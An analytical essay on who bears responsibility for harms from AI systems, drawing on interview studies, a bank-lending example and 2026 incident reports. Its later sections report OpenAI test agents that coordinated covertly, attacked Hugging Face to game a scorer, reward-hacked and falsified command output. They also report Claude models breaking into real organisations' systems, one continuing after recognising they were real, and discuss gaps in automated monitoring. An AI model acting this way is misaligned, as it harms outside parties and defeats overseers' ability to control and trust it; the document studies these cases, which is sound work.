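A supplier may also stay involved after the sale. According to *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), organisations often keep control of the components they provide to others as services. The supplier of the matching program could therefore change it months after the data scientist had finished her tests. This makes it harder for the supplier to claim that it handed over a finished product, and for the data scientist to claim that she knows what she is using.

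### Ties that remain, and three remedies

Widder and Nafus's participants could see harm when they stepped outside their role. One man had acquaintances who asked whether his work got people killed by drones, and he felt he couldn't answer no. A woman whose team automated quality control received a prospective client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would record a worker's rest as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew.

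Another participant's team provided tools for detecting whether a picture contains a face, but removed parts that would have made it too easy to identify whose face it was. Anyone could still train a model to do that, but it would take more work. These engineers were also single links in a chain, but they found something they could do about it. The garment case is less encouraging, because that team apparently didn't feel able to refuse a project openly and ended it by delaying.

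Widder and Nafus propose three remedies, none of which they tested. One accepts that systems are built in modules and makes each person's ethical duties explicit. Companies could pass along a model card, a short document on what a model is for and where it fails, and each could add what it knows. The matching company would enter its success rate for each group of applicants, and the bank would enter how Model B treats a blank. This is easy to introduce because nobody has to work very differently. But the people a system affects have no place in the process, and regulators and journalists would still have to deal with harms that companies don't want to discuss. The interviews also give reason to doubt the cards' quality, since companies often gave such paperwork to contractors.

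A more demanding remedy is to strengthen the connections between companies. Customers could ask suppliers whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it had earned a decent wage, and could require answers in their contracts. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, recalls that Nike at first disavowed the sweatshops that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them. Stronger connections would make harmful uses harder but would not prevent them all, and the people harmed might still go unheard.

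The last proposal is to give up modular development and build software with the people it will affect. Widder and Nafus's example is a patient intake form that the anthropologist Mary Gray and her colleagues developed with community health workers in North Carolina. The form took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones. Investors who want a product to reach millions of people are unlikely to like this approach. Even such a project also needs compilers and other general tools that others have built.

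The second remedy seems the most practical for the bank. The bank would have found the problem by asking the supplier one question about recent immigrants, but someone had to think of that question. Immigrants who knew that their rent payments seldom appeared in the records could have suggested it in a single meeting, so the bank could use a small part of the third remedy without spending two years on it.

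### The person who cannot pass it on

If everyone passes responsibility along, it may end up with the last person in the chain. In the 2019 interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, that person was the user. The researchers interviewed six developers at five companies, whose products ranged from medical software to vehicles. They looked for commitment to ethics, meaning a concern together with some action to address it.

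All six developers considered ethics useful but said their development practices did not take it into account. Five worried that their systems might cause harm, and four had done something about it. R3, who led the development of a healthcare system, said the company had removed functions to make the product more predictable. Even with these precautions, the developers felt that doctors or factory workers had to judge the system's advice for themselves.

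Six people are too few to show how common this attitude is. The researchers also didn't put all the blame on the developers. They concluded that the developers lacked the skills to assess a system's social effects and could not be expected to do so without training and help.

Passing responsibility along can leave an operator in what *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

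Elish developed the concept from well-known accidents, such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic, and from the media coverage of them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's observation that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification covered, and that no certification covered the interaction between pilot and automation. That left the pilot as the only possible malfunction. The bank's supplier and data scientist could use the same defence, because each part had passed its own test.

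*Unsafe at any AUC* also mentions the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but also that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. So a person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. The complaint is that the blame stops with that person, although other people's decisions also contributed to the failure.

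Experts can help cause this. Suppose the bank requires a loan officer to approve each refusal, but gives her two minutes and shows her only the score. She cannot discover that the rent records are missing, but her name will be on the refusal. A manager set the time limit. The data scientist designed the screen and could have added a warning for applicants whose records the program had not found.

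Experts can also take the blame themselves, because inside a company the person nearest to a failure may be the engineer who wrote the code. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, the head of its American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. The engineers were not innocent, but American prosecutors later charged the company's former chief executive as well. Whether an expert creates a moral crumple zone or becomes one therefore depends on where the investigation stops. The expert avoids blame if it stops at the loan officer, and the executives avoid blame if it stops at the expert.

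It isn't clear that the public always blames the nearest human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) suggests that people do when a human and an AI system share responsibility, since participants shifted responsibility onto the human, even when they were that human. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites conflicting research on automated driving. In one study, people blamed the automated driver less when both drivers had erred, and in another they blamed it more. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) criticised the person who had used a badly behaved AI system, and some blamed its programmer. Those who knew more about AI often blamed the user's poor instructions. The developers took a similar view in 2019, so technical knowledge may make people more likely to blame users. None of these studies shows whom a court or an employer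 would blame.

### A duty to look ahead

Hedlund and Persson, before their interviews about the distribution of responsibility, made a philosophical case that experts can't hand everything on. They mean people with first-hand knowledge of AI technology, such as researchers, engineers and programmers. They are concerned with forward-looking responsibility, which someone can have without having caused the problem and without having to solve it alone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

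1. People can only be responsible for what they can influence.
2. Among those who have influence, greater capacity to bring about a good outcome, or a better position from which to do so, brings greater responsibility.
3. AI experts understand the technology better than other people, they build it, and some of them advise the governments that regulate it.
4. So AI experts have a greater responsibility than others to avoid harmful effects of AI that they could foresee.

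If "could" in the conclusion covers only effects an expert already has in mind, she can avoid responsibility by not thinking about them. Outsiders can't easily check whether she failed to foresee an effect, because they lack the necessary knowledge. Hedlund and Persson therefore use the distinction between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of an unjustified risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person doesn't know of the risk but should have. They conclude that experts must make a reasonable effort to find out how their work might affect safety and democracy, even if no law or manager requires it.

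Hedlund and Persson borrow part of this from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that scientists must weigh the consequences of being wrong before they make a claim. They extend the duty to experts who aren't scientists, and then to the effects of technology that works exactly as intended. Their example is a recommender algorithm that keeps people on a platform by showing them more of what they already like. As a side effect, its users may seldom meet an opinion they disagree with. The second extension is bolder, because a scientist who considers whether a claim is wrong is still doing science, whereas predicting what a recommender will do to democratic debate takes political knowledge that programmers don't usually have.

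Hedlund and Persson recognise that a programmer who writes one piece of the code may be unable to foresee such an effect. They therefore assign much of the responsibility to AI experts as a profession, whose knowledge includes everything its members would know if they pooled their knowledge. This is the weakest step in their argument. They say that members of a profession adopt its values and rules and hold exclusive rights in return, but AI experts need no licence and have no such rights. Experts in different companies also mostly don't share what they know. The supplier's engineers and the data scientist together knew enough to predict what would happen to the immigrants, but the profession could have foreseen it only in the sense that these people could have talked to each other.

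Hedlund and Persson also don't extend the duty to deciding which values AI should promote, because that would increase experts' already large influence. They want experts to explain the technology and warn of side effects, so that others can decide democratically. In the bank, the data scientist would have to show the board both models but could not choose between them herself.

Hedlund and Persson illustrate the duty with two cases. Twitter investigated whether its algorithm favoured certain political views and published the finding that it amplified the right more than the left. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, told the US Senate and the European Parliament that the company knew its recommendations did harm and had hidden this. Hedlund and Persson found the Twitter case hopeful. But Twitter dismissed Rumman Chowdhury about a year after she helped to announce the results,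 and Haugen had left Facebook before she testified. Both cases suggest that the duty is hard to combine with a career.

### Being answerable after release

Eleanor Drage, Kerry McInerney and Jude Browne asked employees of a large multinational technology company who is responsible for AI. They interviewed 63 people in 2020 and 2021, from graduates to senior staff, in marketing, law and human resources as well as AI research. They left "responsibility" undefined, and their analysis draws on 56 passages about it from 27 of the interviews.

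The employees disagreed about who was responsible. Some thought everyone shared responsibility, while others divided it among teams or gave it to one person, such as the engineer, the product owner or the chief executive. One employee spoke of a "chain of custody", in which a data scientist should always be able to identify who is responsible one link upstream. Widder and Nafus use the chain to explain why people feel no responsibility, whereas this employee wanted to use it to keep track of who was responsible.

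In practice the chain broke because people left, and some products, which employees called "orphaned", no longer had an owner. One engineer didn't want a problem to be passed back up the chain, because fixing it meant debugging instead of doing more interesting work. Another employee said that engineers become scapegoats because they are the ones doing the work, and that the speed of development leaves them no time to think beyond the next task.

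Drage and colleagues draw on feminist philosophy to argue that the company was mistaken to look for an owner when something had gone wrong, since people then protected themselves. They propose treating responsibility as being answerable to the people a system affects, throughout the system's life. This means maintaining old systems, noticing when their results get worse, switching them off when necessary, and admitting mistakes without fear of becoming the scapegoat. Companies would have to reward this maintenance, which now brings little prestige.

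The proposal has an advantage over Hedlund and Persson's because it depends less on foresight. The data scientist may have had no reason to suspect the matching program before the launch. Three months later, anyone assigned to check the bank's own records would see that it had approved 39 per cent of immigrants instead of 56. But the proposal depends more on the employer, since nobody can look after a system for years without time and access. Drage and colleagues admit that a for-profit company may not provide these, and that the caring may fall to junior staff.

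Their evidence for the problem is better than their evidence for the remedy. The company helped them find their first interviewees, and participants may have been unusually sympathetic to a project on gender and technology, but it's hard to see why that would lead anyone to make up stories of orphaned products. The remedy, lasting answerability, comes mainly from the philosophy, and no team at the company tested it for them.

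### What an expert can fairly be asked to carry

One good reply to these critics is that many engineers lack the authority to act. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said that nobody had given him time in a normal week to think about responsible AI. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but had no chance to take part in it. It seems unfair to hold experts responsible for decisions they would have opposed if they have no say even in the ethical decisions they support.

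They may also lack information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers have created. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, as in the bank. An engineer inside the company is in no better position. The maker of a general tool can't foresee every use that thousands of organisations will find for it, so if a form asks her to list them all, she will fill it in without making anyone safer.

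The reply also has a political side. Executives choose the business, the deadline and the size of the team, and if a scandal ends with an engineer's dismissal, they can leave all three unchanged. On this view, writing about the ethics of engineers helps executives, however critical it is meant to be.

Both sides accept Hedlund and Persson's first premise, that people can't be responsible for what they can't influence. The critics need only add that some influence brings some duty. Such a duty could involve making tools harder to misuse, as the face-detection team did. To reject the critics' claim, the engineers would have to say that only full control creates responsibility. But nobody in a long chain has full control, including a chief executive who depends on another company's model, so this defence would also excuse the people whom the engineers want to hold responsible.

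The critics also need to show that the expert could have learned about the harm at a reasonable cost, and here the answer varies from person to person. In the case of the missing rent records, it might look like this:

| | What they could find out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's engineer | That matching fails more often for immigrants, but probably not how the bank treats a blank | Report the success rate for each group |
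| Bank's data scientist | Both facts, by asking the supplier or checking a sample | Stop Model B from counting a blank as a failure to pay |
| Head of lending | What the team reports, and more if they ask | Delay the launch |
| Loan officer | Only the score | Pass on complaints |

The data scientist has the weakest excuse, because checking a sample might take her an afternoon. The supplier's engineer has a better one but still owed the bank a more informative figure than 82.5 per cent. The academic with the general optimisation method has the best excuse, since he could not have learned about this bank with any reasonable effort. "I am only one link" is therefore a poor defence close to the point of use and a fairly good one far from it, but Widder and Nafus's participants gave it in both places.

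The political objection assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility, so that executives lose whatever engineers take on. Morally this is false, since two people who commit a burglary together are each fully responsible for it. In practice, though, investigators and journalists have limited time and may stop looking once they have an engineer's name. The objection is a good reason to keep investigating after finding an engineer at fault, but it doesn't show that the engineer was blameless. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while the company that uses the system remains primarily responsible. Under such a rule, the data scientist's responsibility wouldn't reduce the bank's.

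The case is harder if the data scientist finds the missing records and reports them, and the head of lending launches anyway. The data scientist dealt with the part she could influence and told the person who could deal with the rest, so she hasn't passed the problem along in the critics' sense. She might still be able to prevent the harm by going to the regulator, at the risk of her job. Hedlund and Persson praise Haugen for doing something similar, but they don't say when an ordinary employee has to make such a sacrifice. They set that question aside as one that concerns every member of society.

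## Whether AI systems develop beyond their makers' control

The data scientist who missed the gaps in the rent records would have a better excuse if the system had changed after her tests in a way the tests could not have revealed. Participants in the Australian interviews hinted at this excuse when they said learning systems surprise their makers.

"Developing" can mean several things. Somebody may retrain a model on new data, or its users' behaviour may feed back into it. Training may produce behaviour that nobody specified. An agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, may go about the task in a way its makers did not expect. AI may also do part of the research that builds its successors. Control can also mean several things, since an expert who can't predict what a system will do may still be able to notice what it is doing and switch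 it off.

### How a system can change

When a bank retrains its loan model every January on the previous year's loans, the model keeps learning, but only about people who got loans, since refused applicants have nothing to repay. Retraining therefore corrects a model that is too generous to a group, because the defaults appear in the next year's data, but not one that is so harsh that the group gets no loans.

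Even a model that starts out right can go wrong in this way. Suppose 100 people in a district borrow each year, and each has a 92 per cent chance of repaying. With the earlier figures of 100 gained from a repaid loan and 900 lost on a default, the bank gains an average of 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 900 = 20 per loan, so it should keep lending there. But the model estimates the repayment rate from last year's loans alone, and it rejects every applicant from the district if the estimate falls below the break-even point of 90 per cent. This happens when more than ten of the 100 borrowers default, which has a probability of about 18 per cent in any one year and about 62 per cent over five years. The district then stays excluded, because the bank makes no new loans there that could prove the model wrong.

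The data scientist could truthfully say that she never told the model to abandon the district. But she chose when to retrain it and on which records. She could also have asked the bank to lend to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If only 85 per cent of them repaid, each loan would lose 50 on average, so a sample of 50 loans would cost the bank 2,500, which is what it earns from 25 repaid loans. Credit analysts also try to infer how refused applicants would have behaved, but they have to rely on assumptions they can't test with the bank's own records.

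Feedback from users is harder to manage because it depends on people outside the team. Applicants who learn that Model B gives higher scores for regular electricity payments might put a relative's bill in their own name, and the model's forecasts would get worse although nobody had changed the code. If loan officers can overrule the score and the bank later retrains the model with their approvals as correct answers, the model will start to reproduce their sympathies. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release in 2016, after users had led it to post racist messages. The company had not predicted this, but it could read the messages and stop the program. Experts can still decide which of the users' actions become training data and how often someone checks the result.

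Many AI systems do not keep learning after release. A large language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so later surprises usually come from something that training had already produced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Because hitting targets earned points, it kept circling to collect the same ones and never finished the course. Developers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend. The expert who writes the reward can correct it or discard the model, but she doesn't choose the behaviour that training produces and may learn of it only when somebody checks what the system is doing.

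An agent's behaviour is less certain on longer tasks. If each step independently has a one in a thousand chance of breaking a rule, the agent will break at least one rule in about 1 per cent of ten-step tasks and 63 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the agent meets next, so one error can lead to others. The expert can hardly foresee every step, but she grants the permissions, sets the time limit and decides which actions need a person's approval.

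### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems would cause some harms for which nobody could answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it acquires or changes through experience, and its manufacturer did not write them.
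3. So there are cases in which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what the machine does.
4. The machine itself can't be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm in those cases.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected society to face the gap.

The third step wrongly assumes that people can't control what they can't predict. A dog's owner can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite and can keep hers on a lead. Similarly, the data scientist can't predict which district will have a bad year, but she can know that some district will and that the model won't recover from it. Matthias could reply that a lead helps only against a foreseeable kind of harm. The conclusion does still follow when a system causes a kind of harm that no reasonable test or precaution would have revealed, but this covers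 far fewer cases than the term "learning machines" suggests.

Other critics object to the word "autonomy". Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and Mario Verdicchio, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2017 that computer scientists use it for programs that run without further instructions, while other people hear a claim about freedom. They thought the confusion encouraged "sociotechnical blindness", a failure to see the people and decisions that every AI system depends on. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has similarly argued that speaking of AI as a thing with powers of its own hides particular techniques and the interests of the organisations that promote them. These critics would object to a sentence like "The model stopped lending in that district" because it leaves out whoever scheduled the retraining.

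However, finding a human decision behind an outcome doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen it. Parents decide to have a child, but they aren't responsible for everything the child later does. Definitions alone therefore can't settle the dispute. Whether a gap exists in a particular case depends on whether somebody could have known about the danger and had the means to prevent it. The security incidents of 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence on both points.

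### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well an unreleased research model and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it ran the agents in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off, so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

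The agents weren't supposed to discuss anything with one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

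Nobody had asked the agents to carry out the attack, and the text they generated while working shows that they recognised it as out of scope. Most joined it anyway, though Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part and called the activity malicious. The attack was pointless even for the test, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get round, and most of them already had an answer that it would have accepted.

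These facts seem to support Matthias. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and no one appears to have predicted that hundreds of separate test runs would combine into one attack. Tests don't normally change a model's weights, but the message board let each agent start from what others had discovered, so by the third day the group could do things that no single agent could have done on the first. This comes closer than the boat race to a system that develops in use.

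But OpenAI staff had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the tests, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. After finding that the agents had taken control of it, responders closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled this response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs that the models were escaping their test environments.

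Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's investigators connected the attack to their own agents only after another alert on 19 July.

The behaviour had also been developing during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. In later reviews, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. The task's designers had not asked for a copy, but their scoring rewarded one. This is the kind of human mistake Johnson and Verdicchio want people to look for, though it would be a stretch to say that whoever made it had chosen an attack on another company.

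After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the surrounding computer systems during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. This is probably the best evidence for the critics of "autonomy", because it suggests that much of the behaviour depended on arrangements people had made. The problem remains, however, because if 1 per cent of 50,000 agents would otherwise attack something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five agents doing so.

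OpenAI's staff could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening. They began shutting down the tests on 19 July, and by 25 July the company had halted all training and use of the research model. They had not predicted the behaviour, and for weeks they did not recognise what they were seeing, but they had the means to stop it throughout. A responsibility gap would require that nobody could have known enough. At OpenAI, different people knew different parts, which looks more like the problem of many hands.

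Future cases might be harder to notice, since noticing depends on accurate records. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false output from commands, all of it small and easy to spot. The investigators never saw an agent alter the underlying record afterwards. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false output in the transcripts unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. If agents became better at falsifying records, people could lose the ability to notice what agents do as well as to predict it, and Matthias's argument would be much stronger.

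The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and examined about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they marked every important removal. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded its safeguards and its own investigation, so the history of missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but no outsider has confirmed that they are complete.

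### Tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so checking a few hundred transcripts by hand would very probably have found nothing.

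The configuration was plainly at fault. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet. The models had orders to break into a fictional target, and they treated the real companies they reached as part of the exercise. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had no barrier to defeat.

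The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing harmful software would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that everything was simulated and published it. The software ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model compromised a company's application and stopped by itself when it found evidence that the company was real. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models behaving better. It also cautions that these were isolated cases rather than a controlled comparison, and with one scenario per model, differences between the scenarios could explain the results equally well.

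The earliest incident happened in April, and nobody noticed any of them until the review in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran.

Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is fair for the models' first contact with real systems, because they had received false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the truth. The operational explanation is also more comfortable for a company that sells the models, although Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

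The incidents leave little of a responsibility gap, because someone could have tested the connection in minutes without predicting anything about Claude. But they also suggest that an investigator should not look only at human choices. The same mistake by Anthropic and Irregular led to an attack that continued in one case and an attack that ended early in another, and the people who made the mistake chose neither outcome. They had control over whether the models could reach the outside world, but much less over what the models did there.

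### How much of the research AI now does

When AI helps to build a system, even the people who approve it may not know in detail how it was built. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part.

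Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. By then over nine tenths of the work had reached at least level 3, but none had reached level 5. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders can't easily tell whether 26 per cent is too high or too low. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, also credits Claude with more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its programs in May.

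A level 4 task puts the expert in the position the bank's board used to hold. The data scientist might ask an AI system to improve Model B for recent immigrants without raising defaults. The system would choose the records and the method, and might find two models that both met her request. Unless it reported this, she would not know there had been a choice. Orr and Davis's practitioners had discretion because the people above them couldn't specify every step. Here the expert is the person above, and the system has the discretion. Unlike the board, she could find out about the choice by reading the code, if she had the time.

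Time to supervise AI agents is getting scarce. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reports on a study of Anthropic's staff based on internal data and 17 interviews. Two of the study's four authors are economists at the company. Engineers were submitting about five times as many code changes as six months earlier, and one described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, by August the agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

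The same study found that agents spend around 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for human input. The work evidently still has to wait for people, so they still have a say in it. But agents produce nothing while they wait, which gives the company a reason to let them ask less often.

Much of the supervision is already automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A monitoring program checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate program flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. No group of people could read them all, so this may be the only workable arrangement. The experts therefore control the systems mostly through the design of the filters. If a filter doesn't flag message boards as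 dangerous, none will be among the 50 transcripts that people see. OpenAI's responders did not recognise that danger in June, even though they had the evidence.

How much AI speeds up the research is also disputed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic called its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR then examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain too.

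The two claims seem to conflict because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared progress with its earlier pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than double. Across METR's full range, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.1 times, so a doubling is possible but not established. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has promised its own analysis.

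Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He may be right, but readers still have to take METR's word. METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

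AI can speed up research without taking it out of human control. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). For now, people supervise the work and decide which models to release. No system at Anthropic builds its own successor, so "self-developing", taken literally, is still an exaggeration.

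How often new models arrive still affects how well experts can understand the ones they are responsible for. If experts need three months to examine a model thoroughly, and a new one arrives every year, they understand the company's best model for nine months of each year. If a new one arrives every six months, they understand the best model for three months out of six. If a new one arrived every three months, they would never understand the best model, because the company would replace each one just as they finished examining it.

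## Whether experts can change what AI companies decide

Experts can keep up with new models only if companies give them time, and responsible-AI staff seldom manage to delay a launch. AI safety researchers may be better placed, since some of them run frontier developers or advise governments. Others are outside evaluators who test a company's models or investigate its incidents.

It is hard to tell when experts have changed a decision, because they may recommend what the company would have done anyway. Suppose the bank's data scientist asks for a month's delay on the same morning that a regulator calls about Model A. If the bank delays, that alone doesn't show whether her request affected the decision. Most of the relevant decisions in 2026 have this problem, because the experts' advice coincided with security incidents, bad publicity and investigations.

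### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal, 2026) describes AI safety as a "space between fields". A field, in this branch of sociology, is an area of social life with its own standards of success. For example, university scientists compete for recognition from other scientists, while companies compete for customers. AI safety researchers work in universities, firms, non-profits and governments without belonging fully to any one field. They occupy a "trading zone", where they can exchange what they have gained in one field, such as a scientific reputation, for a position in another. Only abstracts of this work are public, so readers can't yet check its evidence.

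The paper combines three studies. One examines how technical experiments turn a speculative danger, an AI system that acts against its makers, into something people can look at. An experiment in which a model deceives its supervisors once, in a contrived setting, may serve as an existence proof. It shows that such deception is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. This kind of translation probably helps experts persuade executives, who can dismiss a thought experiment more easily than a transcript.

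Another study maps who publishes with whom and finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect the academic and commercial worlds. The remaining study analyses job advertisements. Thieser and Eyal presented an earlier version in March 2025, based on 168 postings from the careers service 80,000 Hours, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted both academic rigour and industrial innovation, and both independent thought and teamwork.

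Thieser and colleagues think the ambiguity in these advertisements is useful, though one could also read it as a sign of a young profession that hasn't yet decided what it is. In their view, a researcher can move from a university to a company and then to a government institute without changing occupation, as long as nobody has settled whether AI safety is a science, a branch of engineering or a kind of policy work. The advertisements are weak evidence for this view, because employers ask for independent thinkers who work well in teams in almost every skilled job. Comparing them with advertisements for other AI jobs would show whether safety employers are unusual.

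Being able to change jobs also doesn't always give experts leverage. A researcher who can easily find another job risks less by objecting to a decision. But if any organisation in the trading zone might be her next employer, she has a reason not to offend any of them.

### A small world

But the same connections could make safety researchers dependent on the companies and on one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community whose funders, company researchers and evaluators often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes. The foundation Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of transformative AI. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. People in the field told Transformer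 that they generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

Companies can also influence the research that experts would use to persuade them. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. He said researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, but the effect would be hard to see from outside because the projects researchers avoid produce no papers.

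*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that 83.1 per cent of collaboration links stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If people chose collaborators at random, the figure would be 50 per cent for communities of equal size and 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²) if one were four times as large as the other. The two communities are therefore separated, but less sharply than 83 per cent may suggest. The remaining links depend on a handful of authors, and removing even a few of them from the network would leave it far more divided. The analysis doesn't cover the boundary between universities and companies, but Thieser and colleagues found that links across that boundary also depend on individuals.

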